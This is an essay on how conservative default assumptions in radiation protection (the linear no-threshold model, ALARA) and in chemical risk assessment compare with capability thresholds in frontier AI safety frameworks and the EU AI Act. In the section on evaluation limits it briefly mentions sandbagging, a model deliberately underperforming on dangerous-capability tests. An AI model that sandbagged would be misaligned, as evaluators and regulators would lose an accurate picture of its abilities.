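# Conservative Default Assumptions in Radiation Protection as a Precedent for AI Risk Tolerance

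## The radiation rules and the AI thresholds being compared

Radiation protection consists of rules and practices that protect people from ionizing radiation, such as X-rays and gamma rays, which has enough energy to strip electrons from molecules and damage living cells. Large doses cause cancer, but whether very small doses do is uncertain. Regulators have had to write rules despite this uncertainty, and they assume that cancer risk is proportional to dose down to zero, so that no dose is entirely safe. This assumption is called the linear no-threshold model (LNT). In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates civilian reactors and radioactive materials. For about fifty years, it has paired its legal dose limits with a requirement that follows from LNT, which is to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA) even when they are already below the limit.

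Companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the governments that have begun to regulate them, face a similar gap in evidence. They have to decide which abilities make a model too dangerous to release, and how much risk to accept, before anyone has seen harm on the scale they fear. Radiation protection is one of the few fields that has spent decades using rules written under that kind of uncertainty, and people disagree about what to learn from it.

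### Dose, limits and two kinds of harm

Physicists measure radiation dose in two units. The gray measures the energy that radiation deposits in tissue. The sievert weights that energy by how damaging the type of radiation is. For X-rays and gamma rays, one gray equals one sievert. Ordinary doses are usually given in thousandths of a sievert, or millisieverts (mSv). American rules still use an older unit, the rem, which equals 10 mSv.

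The average American receives about 3 mSv a year from natural sources such as radon gas, cosmic rays and rocks, according to the National Research Council's *Health Risks from Exposure to Low Levels of Ionizing Radiation* (2006), better known as BEIR VII. A full-body CT scan gives about 12 mSv. The National Research Council counts anything up to about 100 mSv as a low dose, and nearly all the scientific argument concerns that range. The legal limits fall within it, at 5 rem (50 mSv) a year for workers and 0.1 rem (1 mSv) a year for members of the public, on top of natural background.

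Radiation does harm in two ways, and the rules treat them differently. A cataract or a skin burn appears only after the dose passes a certain level, and gets worse as the dose rises. The NRC calls such effects nonstochastic. Because observation can establish the threshold, a regulator can set a limit safely below it and expect none of these effects. Cancer is a stochastic effect, meaning it occurs by chance. A higher dose makes cancer more likely but not more severe, and nobody has established a threshold for it.

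### Why nobody can measure the risk of a small dose

It is hard to find out whether 10 mSv causes cancer by comparing a large group of people who received it with a similar group who did not, because so many people die of cancer anyway. *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*, a 2026 proposed rule from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, cites BEIR VII's figure that about 20 percent of Americans will die of solid cancers (those other than leukaemia and similar blood cancers). The usual nominal estimate of radiation risk is 5 percent per sievert, so 10 mSv, a hundredth of a sievert, would raise cancer mortality by 0.05 percentage points, from 20 percent to 20.05 percent.

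Statisticians can work out how many people a study needs to detect a difference of that size. By convention they ask for a test that raises a false alarm no more than 5 percent of the time, and that catches a real effect 80 percent of the time (its "power"). With cancer mortality p₁ in the unexposed group and p₂ in the exposed group, the number of people required in each is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

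where 7.85 is the square of 1.96 + 0.84, the two values that correspond to the 5 percent and 80 percent requirements. Putting in 0.20 and 0.2005 gives about ten million people in each group, all followed until death.

| Dose | Added cancer mortality (percentage points) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 mSv | 0.005 | about 1 billion |
| 10 mSv | 0.05 | about 10 million |
| 100 mSv | 0.5 | about 100,000 |
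| 1,000 mSv | 5 | about 1,100 |

In two groups of ten million people, one would expect 2,000,000 cancer deaths among the unexposed and 2,005,000 among the exposed. Chance alone typically shifts the difference between two such groups by about 1,800 deaths, so an excess of 5,000 stands out. With groups of 100,000, the expected excess is 50 deaths and the typical chance variation is about 180, so the excess would be undetectable even if LNT is right.

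The number of people a study needs grows roughly as the inverse square of the dose, as Brenner, Doll and colleagues (2003) explain in *Cancer risks attributable to low doses of ionizing radiation*, a review by fifteen specialists. Cutting the dose by ten cuts the signal by ten, and because random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of people, the study must be a hundred times larger to detect the signal equally well. Even a study of twenty million people might not be conclusive, because the exposed group could differ from the other by 0.05 points just from smoking very slightly more.

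Brenner and colleagues nonetheless found good evidence of extra cancers from about 10 to 50 mSv when people receive the dose all at once, and from about 50 to 100 mSv when it is spread over time. Much of this evidence comes from survivors of the atomic bombings of Japan. Those who received between 5 and 125 mSv died of solid cancers significantly more often than those who received less than 5 mSv, although doctors may have been more likely to record cancer as the cause of death for people who had been nearer the blast. Studies of X-rays during pregnancy provide evidence at a lower dose. In Britain between 1958 and 1961, these X-rays gave the fetus about 6 mSv on average and raised the odds of death from childhood cancer by an estimated 23 percent (95 percent confidence interval: 4 to 48 percent). The effect is easier to detect in this group because the fetus is unusually sensitive to radiation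 and childhood cancer is rare.

For adults who receive small doses over many years, the evidence is harder to interpret. The National Research Council noted that the combined data on nuclear workers were compatible with anything from a reduced risk to twice the risk that the rules assume. *Reevaluation of Radiation Protection Standards* (2025), from the Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory for nuclear research, stresses that studies have consistently failed to show significant harm below 100 mSv at low dose rates, and concludes that current protection may be overly conservative. The worked example shows the weakness in that inference, since a study too small to detect the effect that LNT predicts will usually find nothing significant, whether or not the effect exists. Such studies can still set an upper limit on the risk, and that limit is not especially high. *How could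 loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?* (Pappas, 2026) reports that more recent large studies of nuclear workers do suggest that low doses raise cancer risk.

### The linear no-threshold model and its rivals

LNT bridges the gap with the simplest curve available:

excess risk = slope × dose

Scientists estimate the slope from higher doses, where they can measure the effect, chiefly in the atomic bomb survivors, and then extend the line straight down to zero dose. Pappas reports an NRC estimate, based on this formula, that a dose of 1 mSv every year would raise a person's lifetime risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.35 percent. Seventy years at 1 mSv a year add up to 0.07 sieverts, which at 5 percent per sievert adds 0.35 percentage points.

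Because the model has no threshold, it also predicts deaths from doses that no individual would have reason to notice. If each of a hundred million people received 0.01 mSv, about a tenth of the dose from a return flight between New York and London, the same slope would imply 50 deaths, which no study could confirm or rule out.

Brenner and colleagues describe four alternatives to the straight line, all consistent in principle with epidemiological data at higher doses. The first has a threshold, with zero risk up to some dose and rising risk above it. The second starts with a gentle slope and steepens later, so small doses do some harm but less than LNT predicts. The third shows hormesis, in which small doses are beneficial, perhaps because they stimulate the body's repair mechanisms, and the curve dips below zero before it rises. The fourth is steeper at low doses than at high ones. This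 could happen if a small part of the population were extremely sensitive to radiation, since a modest dose would be enough to give most of those people cancer and larger doses would add few more cases among them.

That last curve matters for the comparison with AI because LNT is not the worst case, though people often describe it that way. Brenner and colleagues expected LNT to overestimate some cancer risks and underestimate others. It is conservative relative to a threshold model or hormesis, the alternatives its critics usually have in mind.

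A physical argument also supports the straight line. At a dose of about 10 mSv from X-rays, most cell nuclei are crossed by only one or a few electron tracks, too far apart for their damage to combine. A tenth of the dose produces a tenth as many tracks. Fewer cells are hit, but each of those cells suffers the same kind of damage and can repair it in the same ways, so the number of resulting cancers should also fall by a factor of ten. This argument assumes that cells respond independently. Critics point to evidence that they do not always do so, and that a small dose can temporarily make cells more resistant to a later one. The NRC's 2026 proposal acknowledges these complications, but it also cites an earlier staff judgement that a true threshold would require either DNA repair to be perfectly effective or a single radiation track to be incapable of harm.

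The NRC adopted LNT as a policy choice and never claimed that science had proved it. The model had underpinned American radiation rules since the late 1950s. When the agency last rewrote its standards, in 1991, it kept the model while conceding that cancer effects at very low doses, and their proportionality to dose, "are not firmly established". The NRC's *Linear No-Threshold Model and Standards for Protection Against Radiation* (2021), which rejected three petitions against LNT, quotes the 1991 reasoning: "In the absence of convincing evidence that there is a dose threshold", or that low doses are beneficial, the linear model remained appropriate for setting standards. This policy placed the burden of proof on anyone who believed that small doses were harmless.

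In the same 2021 decision, the NRC said that it uses LNT only as the basis of a regulatory framework, not to assess the actual risk of low doses. This distinguishes risk assessment, estimating how large a risk is, from risk management, deciding what to do about it. In practice the agency has not kept the two apart, since its figure of 20.35 percent is a risk estimate derived from LNT.

### How ALARA works beneath the limits

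If cancer had a known threshold, a regulator could set the dose limit below it and require nothing more. The NRC does this for skin damage. Under LNT, however, a dose limit doesn't separate safe doses from unsafe ones. A worker just below the limit has almost the same risk as a worker just above it, and any further cut in dose reduces the risk proportionally. Only a dose of zero would eliminate the risk, and that would mean giving up nuclear power and much of nuclear medicine. ALARA is a compromise that calls for reducing doses as long as the reduction is reasonable, given its cost and the value of the activity.

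The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body whose advice most countries follow, recommended keeping doses "as low as practicable" in 1959 and later changed the wording to "reasonably achievable". In the United States, this requirement applies to everyone who holds an NRC licence, including hospitals and universities as well as power plants, as McDermott (2026) notes in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. A plant that has to repair a radioactive pipe might add shielding, rehearse the job to shorten it, or use a remote-controlled tool. Compliance depends on whether the licensee has taken reasonable steps to track and reduce exposures, not on whether it has reached the lowest dose technically achievable.

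If LNT is correct, the limits alone would permit considerable risk. David Richardson, a radiation epidemiologist at the University of California, Irvine, told Pappas that a worker who received the full 50 mSv every year of a career would add 20 percentage points to their lifetime risk of cancer. Few workers receive nearly that much, and the mean dose in the major studies of nuclear workers that Brenner and colleagues reviewed was about 20 mSv. ALARA applies to the wide range between the legal limit and the doses people receive, where it can be much stricter than the limit. For example, the ALARA objective for tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, in the waste water of nuclear plants is 3 millirem (0.03 mSv) a year, which is 3 percent of the limit for the public.

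The word "reasonably" makes ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") vague, which is its weak point. A dosimeter badge can show whether a worker has exceeded the dose limit, but no instrument can measure when further reductions stop being reasonable. The NRC gave this vagueness as one of its reasons for proposing in 2026 to remove ALARA from its regulations while keeping the dose limits and a linear model.

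### Capability thresholds and safety frameworks

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models of their day. A single model can write software, answer questions about virology and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. These abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one, and the developer finds out what the model can do largely by testing it. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests for abilities that could cause serious harm, such as guiding a novice through the steps of making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network.

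The results feed into a safety framework, a policy in which a developer sets out what it will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. Anthropic and OpenAI published the first of these in late 2023, and more than a dozen companies followed after signing voluntary commitments linked to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry association of leading developers, describes how they work. A developer begins with threat modelling, which means tracing the steps by which someone using a model, or the model itself, could cause a catastrophe. It then identifies the ability that would make those steps feasible, and this becomes a capability threshold. If tests show that a model has reached the threshold, the developer must assess the danger more closely and add safeguards. It may release the model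 or train it further only if it judges the residual risk (the risk that remains with the safeguards in place) acceptable. The frameworks mostly cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that act outside human control.

In its framework, as the Frontier Model Forum quoted it in June 2025, Meta looked for capabilities "essential to enabling the realization of a threat scenario" and gave "PhD level proficiency in biology" as an example. This is less precise than the limit of 50 mSv, because biologists with doctorates differ a great deal in what they can do, and the phrase does not specify which tasks count or how reliably a model must perform them. It also contains no estimate of how likely a catastrophe becomes once a model crosses the threshold. A few writers want thresholds that state a probability and a severity of harm, but most of the frameworks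 rely on descriptions like Meta's and on the developer's judgement.

Many developers also judge a model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools and rival models. This baseline rises as the technology spreads. The Frontier Model Forum itself warned of "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and the total grows large without any one of them crossing a threshold. Radiation limits do not shift in this way, since a worker's 50 mSv limit stays the same even if a neighbouring plant releases more radiation.

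Testing can also show that a capability is present far more easily than it can show that one is absent. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean only that the evaluators phrased the request badly, gave the model too little time or the wrong software tools, or stopped after too few attempts. The model may also have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task. At 95 percent confidence, this rules out only a success rate above about 3 percent, and only for the methods the evaluators tried. At a success rate of 1 percent, someone who made a thousand attempts would still succeed about ten times.

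*Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue et al., 2025), a statement of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants, observes that benchmarks fail to capture the complexity of the real world, and that simple design choices can greatly change the results of evaluations of an AI system's values. It calls for more precise ways of measuring AI risk, partly to reduce "the need for large safety margins". Radiation regulators would recognise this reasoning, since a regulator who cannot measure a risk has to allow for it.

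The comparison has limits even when it covers only the evidence. An epidemiologist who finds no excess cancer at 10 mSv can calculate how large a study would have been needed to detect it, but an AI evaluator has no equivalent formula to account for prompting methods that nobody has invented yet. Radiation scientists can also extrapolate from the relationship between dose and cancer risk measured in atomic bomb survivors. No such record exists for catastrophic harm from AI, and the Frontier Model Forum says that when developers quantify this risk at all, the numbers often come from consulting experts.

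### Four readings of the radiation record

People draw four different lessons for AI from the history of radiation protection. Some hold that when evidence cannot settle how dangerous something is, regulators should assume the worse possibility until evidence rules it out. Critics reply that stacking conservative assumptions multiplies costs for very little gain in safety. Opponents of AI safety rules argue that such rules would repeat the overregulation they believe crippled nuclear power. Others think developers and governments should first state how much risk they will tolerate, then derive capability thresholds from that.

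## What a default assumption is and who should choose it

All four readings depend on what a regulator should assume when evidence is lacking. A default assumption is the one an assessor must use then, unless someone meets the stated conditions for departing from it. LNT is the default for low doses of radiation, but the general theory of defaults comes from an American debate in the early 1980s about chemicals that might cause cancer.

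### Inference options and written guidelines

In 1983 the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*. Congress had asked whether new procedures could improve the way agencies judged cancer risks. In the opening chapter, "The Nature of Risk Assessment", the Council's committee divided risk assessment into four steps. An assessor works out whether a substance can cause cancer, how the number of cancers changes with the dose, how much of the substance reaches people, and how much harm results. At many points in these steps the data do not determine the answer. The committee counted 25 such points in the first step and 13 in the second, and it called the scientifically plausible choices at each point "inference options".

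For example, some benign tumours probably turn malignant and others probably do not, so when a chemical gives mice benign tumours, the assessor has to decide whether to count them as evidence of cancer. Counting them is often the more conservative choice, because it makes the chemical more likely to look dangerous.

The choice of a dose-response curve can matter even more. The largest animal study of the time used 24,000 mice, and its designers aimed only to find the dose that raised the number of tumours by 1 percent. Regulators often care about much smaller risks, between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000. Several curves usually fit the measured data reasonably well but predict different risks at lower doses. In one case the committee cited, scientists used three curves to calculate how much of a carcinogenic nitrosamine would cause cancer in one rat in a million. Two curves gave 0.03 and 0.04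 parts per billion, and the third gave 2.7, which is 90 times the lowest figure.

In the next chapter, the National Academies' *Inference Guidelines for Risk Assessment*, the committee favoured making these choices once and writing them down, rather than making them afresh for every chemical. It used the term "default option" for the choice that appears best "in the absence of data to the contrary". Without written defaults, an assessor could pick cautious options for a chemical the agency wanted to restrict and lenient ones for a chemical it wanted to leave alone, and outsiders would struggle to notice. Presenting every plausible option and letting the reader decide would not help either. Even two options at each of 40 points would give about a trillion combinations, and the committee thought the resulting range of estimates would be too wide to be useful to a regulator or the public.

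The study of radiation had already influenced the most important of these defaults. Regulators once set permissible radiation exposures much as they did for ordinary poisons, by applying a safety factor to a specified exposure. During the 1950s debate over fallout from nuclear weapons tests, evidence emerged for the theory that there is no threshold dose below which the risk of cancer disappears. Other evidence suggested that the theory might also apply to chemicals.

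Industry's main objection to written defaults was that they would tie regulators to outdated science. The committee took this seriously and compared two guidelines on benign tumours to show how much a default's effect depends on its wording. A group of federal agencies had agreed to count benign tumours unless there was "definitive evidence" that the chemical could not cause malignant ones, but they did not define such evidence. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates workplaces, instead listed its minimum requirements, including at least two lifetime studies in each of two mammal species and tissue slides that a qualified pathologist had examined in person. OSHA's exception was narrower, but a company could find out in advance what it had to produce. The agencies' wording allowed for new kinds of evidence but left companies to guess what would be enough.

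OSHA's experience also shows that too much procedure can make a default fail. After completing only seven rulemakings in nine years, the agency wrote its guidelines as binding regulations to avoid arguing the same scientific questions over every chemical. The guidelines took three years and produced a record of more than 250,000 pages, and by 1983 OSHA had not applied them to any chemical. The committee preferred guidelines that bind the agency until it formally changes its policy but let outsiders argue that a default is wrong, in general or for a particular chemical.

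### Why assessment and management do not fully separate

The report's best-known advice is to keep risk assessment distinct from risk management. If the cost of a ban can influence the estimate of the danger, people have reason to distrust both the estimate and the ban. Industry groups wanted to move assessment into a separate body outside the agencies. The National Academies committee rejected this in the closing chapter, *Recommendations*. Its survey of agencies found no clear evidence that separate staffs reduced improper influence, and it saw practical drawbacks in separating them. Assessors need to know which controls managers are considering, and managers need assessors to tell them how uncertain the estimates are.

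The committee also conceded that risk assessment involves policy choices. Where the science doesn't favour any option, an assessor may choose one because it is more or less cautious. The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" and pointed out that they remain policy even when a scientist makes them. It therefore proposed to split the work of choosing defaults. A board of experts would discard options that the science could not support and comment on the rest. The public would then comment, and public officials would choose among the remaining options. Members disagreed about whether the board should recommend one option when scientists were divided, because some thought this would present subjective judgement as science.

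Adam Finkel, who served on a later National Research Council committee, explained more fully why the choice involves values. In *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* (1994), he described a traveller who doesn't know whether the airport will have a 20-minute queue or none. She won't plan for the average, because missing a plane is much worse than waiting for one.

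His example can be put into numbers. Let p be the probability of a queue, W the cost of wasting 20 minutes and M the cost of missing the plane. If she allows for the queue, her expected loss is (1 − p) × W. If she doesn't, it is p × M. She should therefore allow for the queue whenever

p > W / (W + M)

If missing a plane is 19 times as bad as wasting 20 minutes, a traveler should allow time for a queue if the chance of one is above 5 percent. If the two are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 percent.

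The same arithmetic applies to a regulator deciding whether ambiguous data show that a substance is harmful or harmless. A regulator who always chooses the more likely interpretation is also judging that failing to regulate a real hazard is exactly as bad as regulating a harmless substance. Finkel added that a scientist can wait for more evidence, but a regulator who waits has in effect accepted the present level of risk.

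Critics have also used this point against conservative defaults. An article on risk assessment from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes complaints in the federal government's 1990 regulatory programme that assessors were building arbitrary safety margins into supposedly scientific estimates. On this view, the margin is a value judgement that the officials who manage risk should make. MacGillivray (2019) notes that citizen groups and scientists, as well as industrialists, have distrusted risk assessments, often because they believed the assessments concealed value judgements. These are good reasons for officials to choose the defaults openly, but weaker reasons to do without defaults, because an assessor who reports only a best estimate is still making a value judgement, and it is less visible.

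### The dispute over when to depart from a default

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted its first cancer guidelines, less than a page long, in 1976. It issued a new set ten years later, partly in response to the 1983 report, whose recommendation for inference guidelines it cited (EPA 1986). Over the following years, the debate shifted from whether to have defaults to when an assessor may abandon one. A National Research Council committee concluded in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) that EPA needed stated principles for choosing its defaults and for departing from them. The committee argued that without these principles, neither the agency nor the public could judge whether a default was wise, and the agency could not decide consistently how to fill gaps where it had no default.

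The committee could not agree on the principles, and it printed two opposing appendices. Finkel wrote one for the members who wanted EPA to judge every default by two equal standards, its scientific plausibility and its tendency to protect public health. He did not want the agency to adopt the most frightening assumption, since an implausible one would fail the first standard.

Finkel also distinguished the level of conservatism from the amount. The level is how unlikely an estimate is to fall below the true risk, and the amount is how far the estimate lies above the central one. For example, physicists could give a 99th-percentile estimate of the speed of light that exceeds their best estimate by only one mile per second. An agency can therefore keep the same level of conservatism for decades while the amount shrinks as knowledge improves. If he is right, better measurement makes the same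 policy less burdensome.

According to the opposing appendix, which the National Academies published alongside Finkel's, EPA already practised plausible conservatism when it selected its defaults. On this view, the priority should now be to make full use of the science, whereas Finkel's proposal would add more conservative value judgements. In *Risk assessment*, McClellan (2003) later developed a similar view into a research strategy in which scientists identify the largest sources of uncertainty and run the studies that could replace a general default with facts about the particular chemical.

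Both sides wanted better science, but they disagreed about what to do when a less protective theory becomes more plausible than the default without being proven. Under the airport formula, the answer depends on how an agency weighs the two possible errors. Suppose the evidence now gives a 70 percent probability that a chemical is harmless at low doses. An agency that weighs both errors equally should drop the default, while one that considers an unnecessary death far worse than unnecessary spending should keep it, perhaps until the probability reaches 95 percent. Toxicology experiments can't determine how much worse one error is than the other, so someone has to choose both the default and the standard of proof for departing from it.

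In its 2009 report *Science and Decisions*, the National Research Council returned to the question of when research should displace a default. The committee again included Finkel. A later National Academies text cites the report for the view that many of EPA's defaults have a scientific basis and can be adequate for some assessments. This suggests that a default may be the best-supported general hypothesis, rather than merely an admission of ignorance, even when nobody has tested it on the substance in question.

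### Chloroform in drinking water

Chlorine kills dangerous microbes in drinking water but also produces small amounts of chloroform, which causes tumours in rodents. For each contaminant, EPA sets a health goal at the level where it expects no harm, with a margin of safety. It then sets an enforceable limit as close to that goal as feasible. Its default for carcinogens resembled LNT. EPA assumed that every dose carried some risk if the evidence supported a linear dose-response relationship or was insufficient to show a nonlinear one. It therefore proposed a goal of zero for chloroform in 1994.

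Under the revised guidelines that EPA (1996) proposed, an assessor could drop the default assumption of linearity if adequate data on how a substance causes cancer showed that linearity was "not the most reasonable working judgment" and supported a nonlinear mechanism. An expert panel convened under EPA's auspices found such a mechanism for chloroform. The chemical appeared to kill cells rather than alter their DNA directly, and the tumours came from the rapid growth of replacement cells. A dose too small to kill cells should therefore cause no cancer.

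In March 1998 EPA accepted this. It calculated a goal of 600 parts per billion for cancer, which included a thousandfold margin below the dose that the animal studies implied was safe. It then halved the goal to 300 because chloroform can also damage the liver. In December, however, it issued a final goal of zero, though it still called the science behind the nonlinear approach "well founded". EPA wanted its Science Advisory Board to review the question before it departed from a long-held policy, but could not complete that review before a legal deadline.

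Chlorine manufacturers sued, and the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled for them in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. E.P.A.* (2000). The manufacturers accepted the linear default and argued only that EPA had to follow the evidence for departing from it. The Safe Drinking Water Act required the agency to use the best available science, which Judge Stephen Williams read as the best available at the time, since future evidence could always contradict present findings. EPA had called a nonzero goal a major change that would set a precedent. Williams replied that it would be "a change in result, not in policy", because the guidelines already provided for exceptions. EPA had also argued that it was uncertain how much of people's exposure to chloroform comes from water. Williams wrote that this uncertainty might justify choosing 70 parts per billion instead of 300, but could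 not justify a number outside that range.

EPA's goal of zero chloroform was not enforceable, but it had practical effects. At one contaminated site, EPA had set a clean-up target of 6 parts per billion, assuming that chloroform carried some risk at any dose. A court struck down the goal, and EPA then removed it from its regulations.

The court ruled against EPA on chloroform because the agency had concluded that its grounds for departing from the default were met and then refused to depart. The court did not decide whether a conservative default is wise. In 1992 it had upheld zero goals for other known or probable carcinogens. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary, *International Fabricare Inst. v. EPA*, the court found in that case that EPA had not ignored evidence that low doses might be less hazardous than people believed. Three years after the chloroform ruling, the D.C.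 Circuit (2003) heard a similar complaint about EPA's standards for radium, uranium and other radioactive substances in drinking water. The judges found that EPA's reliance on current federal radiation guidance was consistent with the best available science, according to a later summary by the U.S. Department of Justice.

The departure from the default for chloroform also depended on the expert panel's biological explanation of why low doses should be harmless. Studies that had failed to find cancers at low doses would have been weak evidence on their own, as they are for radiation.

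### The parts of a default, applied to AI

These disputes suggest that a well-made default has five parts: a condition that triggers it, the assumption itself, grounds for departing from it, a named decision-maker and a review date. The European Union's AI Act contains a rule with most of these parts. Under that rule, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities" and therefore to pose systemic risk.

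| Part | EPA's linear default for carcinogens | EU presumption for large models | Typical company threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Evidence of cancer, with inadequate data at low doses | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Tests or expert judgement that a model has a described ability |
| Assumption | Every dose carries some risk | The model poses systemic risk | The model needs closer assessment and stronger safeguards |
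| Grounds for departure | Adequate evidence of a nonlinear mechanism | Substantiated arguments that this model does not pose systemic risk | Mostly the developer's judgement |
| Who decides | EPA, subject to the courts | European Commission | The developer |
| Review | Periodic revision; EPA completed new guidelines in 2005 | The Commission amends the figure when technology requires it | When the developer revises its framework |

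The EU trigger is measurable, like the dose on a dosimeter badge, because a developer can count operations and can usually forecast the total before training ends. Crossing the threshold obliges the developer to evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents, but does not lead to a ban. This fits the 1983 committee's view that worst-case assumptions are better suited to deciding what to investigate than to deciding what controls to impose.

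The threshold measures the resources that went into a model rather than what the model can do, which is a weakness because developers can reach the same ability with fewer operations as training methods improve. A fixed threshold therefore gradually becomes less conservative. The Act allows for this by letting the Commission designate models below the threshold and raise or lower the threshold itself.

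A developer that wants to leave the category must show that, exceptionally, its model's specific characteristics keep it from posing systemic risk. EU legislators did not specify what evidence would be enough, and neither did the agencies that asked for "definitive evidence" about benign tumours. The evidence may also be hard to produce. A model's failure on dangerous-capability tests does not rule out the capability, any more than finding no extra cancers at 10 mSv rules out a risk at that dose. An explanation of why the model lacks the capability, comparable to the mechanism for chloroform, would be more persuasive, but evaluators seldom have one.

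Company thresholds are harder to classify, because a capability threshold mainly specifies what happens after a test gives a clear answer, while a default covers the cases where the answer is unclear. If a framework requires stronger safeguards only once tests show that a model has crossed the threshold, the developer's unwritten default is that the model is safe enough until someone proves otherwise. Some companies have instead applied stronger safeguards because they could not rule a capability out. Either choice weighs the risk of unnecessary safeguards against the risk of inadequate ones, and a framework should state which choice the developer has made and what evidence would reverse it.

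A more serious problem, shown in the last two rows of the table, is that a company is both assessor and manager if it runs the tests, interprets ambiguous results, decides whether to release the model and can rewrite the framework. EPA combines the first three roles too, and in the chloroform case it let a management decision override its own scientific finding. EPA erred on the side of caution, whereas a company's commercial interest usually favours release. More importantly, the manufacturers could take EPA to court and hold it to its published guidelines, but outsiders have no comparable way to enforce a company's purely voluntary framework.

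Moving the evaluators to another department would probably not be enough, given what the 1983 committee found about separate staffs. Its own remedies apply more directly. The committee wanted a written assessment that distinguishes evidence from policy and explains every departure from a default, and an independent panel to review it before the decision. Panel members could not work for the agency or have a substantial financial interest in the substance under review. The panel's opinion would be public but would not bind the agency. The committee wanted the same scrutiny for important decisions *not* to regulate, which for an AI developer would include a finding that a new model falls below a threshold.

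Independent review takes time, and developers under competitive pressure may object to waiting for it. The committee allowed an agency to act first and seek review promptly afterwards only when the agency needed to limit people's exposure to a hazard immediately. Applied to AI, that exception would let a developer withhold a model before the reviewers had finished, but not release one.

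## The case for assuming the worse possibility until evidence rules it out

Defenders of conservative defaults apply the reasoning behind the 1983 committee's exception for urgent hazards to scientific uncertainty in general. They want regulators to treat a chemical, a dose of radiation or an AI model as dangerous if experts find the danger plausible, until good evidence shows that it isn't. They argue that missing a real hazard does more harm than a false alarm, and that whoever profits from a hazard should have to supply the evidence about it. They also argue that fixed assumptions prevent bargaining over each case, and that average estimates understate the danger to people at unusually high risk.

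### Comparing the costs of the two errors

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, L the loss that a precaution would prevent if it is, and C the cost of the precaution. A regulator who wants the lowest expected loss should act when

p × L > C

In Finkel's airport example, the traveller lost something by arriving early only if there was no queue. But a regulator's precaution usually costs the same whether or not the hazard is real, so its cost, C, counts in full here.

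Suppose toxicologists see a 30 percent chance that a solvent causes cancer at the low doses found in drinking water, and expect 20 deaths a year if it does. If the government values preventing a death at $10 million, L is $200 million a year. Filtering out the solvent costs $30 million a year. The expected loss from doing nothing is 0.3 × $200 million, or $60 million, so the regulator should require filters even though the solvent is probably harmless.

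The rule also gives a stopping point, the break-even probability C/L, which here is 15 percent. If new research lowered the estimated chance of harm to 10 percent, the filters would no longer be worth their cost. "Until evidence rules it out" therefore means until evidence brings p below C/L. A larger possible loss lowers that threshold, so stronger evidence is needed to reach it. When the possible loss is a catastrophe, even a very small p can justify a precaution.

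So far the argument treats a dollar of loss and a dollar of cost alike. Finkel, in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989), pointed out that many risk estimates give losses more weight. An agency that regulates on the 95th percentile of its uncertainty, a figure with only a 5 percent chance of being too low, in effect treats an underestimate as 19 times as bad as an overestimate. Finkel later defended this kind of asymmetry by arguing that Congress and the public want it, perhaps because people can recover from wasted money more easily than from a fatal illness. He added that conservatism does not determine how much to spend on saving a life. Whether society settled on a dollar or a billion dollars, a conservative agency would still rather err by overspending relative to that amount than by losing more lives than society had meant to accept.

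Even a regulator who minds both errors equally may need to plan for more than the best estimate. In one of Finkel's examples, the best estimate is one death a year, with a 60 percent chance of being right. There is a 20 percent chance that the true figure is 0.1 and a 20 percent chance that it is 10. The average of these possibilities is

0.2 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.62 deaths a year

The high possibility dominates because a risk cannot fall below zero but can turn out to be many times larger than expected.

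Critics answer that agencies have exaggerated p and L for years. Finkel accepted that some estimates would prove far too high. Certain chemicals, for instance, cause kidney tumours in male rats through a protein that other animals and humans may lack, so their true risk to people could be zero. But he denied that the errors all ran in one direction, and he disputed the usual calculation of how much a series of cautious assumptions inflates an estimate. For vinyl chloride, a raw material for plastics that causes liver cancer, a straight line drawn from the high-dose animal groups gave a potency nine times lower than one drawn from the low-dose groups. The enzyme that turns vinyl chloride into a carcinogen becomes saturated at high doses, so risk rises most steeply at the lower doses people receive. He also cited a comparison of 23 substances with both human and animal data. The animal-based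 estimates matched the human ones on average, though some were much too high and others much too low. The comparison leaves out every chemical that gives rodents cancer but has no record of harming people, an objection Finkel anticipated.

Finkel made a similar point about compliance costs. In 1974 an industry study claimed that a proposed workplace limit on vinyl chloride would force PVC manufacturers to raise prices by about 80 percent or shut down. By April 1975, after a court had upheld the limit, the main producers expected price increases of about 5 percent, and by late 1976 sales were booming. Finkel admitted that nobody had systematically compared predicted compliance costs with actual ones, so the case shows only that industry can overestimate costs, just as agencies can overestimate risks.

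### Who should produce the evidence

A company that sells a chemical profits from it and usually knows the most about it, while other people bear much of the risk. Under a conservative default, uncertainty costs the company money, which gives it a reason to pay for research. Finkel observed that scientists had put far more effort into theories that would lower risk estimates, such as thresholds, than into theories that would raise them, such as the idea that chemicals are more harmful in combination. An agency can therefore expect research to correct an initial estimate that is too high, but it may wait a long time for anyone to show that its estimate is too low.

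A conservative default encourages research only if new evidence can change the outcome. If an agency announces that it will always use whichever animal test gives the highest risk, a company gains nothing by paying for another test. Finkel considered this one of the best arguments against conservatism. He later proposed an explicit standard under which EPA would depart from a default when there is "persuasive evidence", reflected in a general consensus of knowledgeable scientists, that the more cautious theory is no longer plausible.

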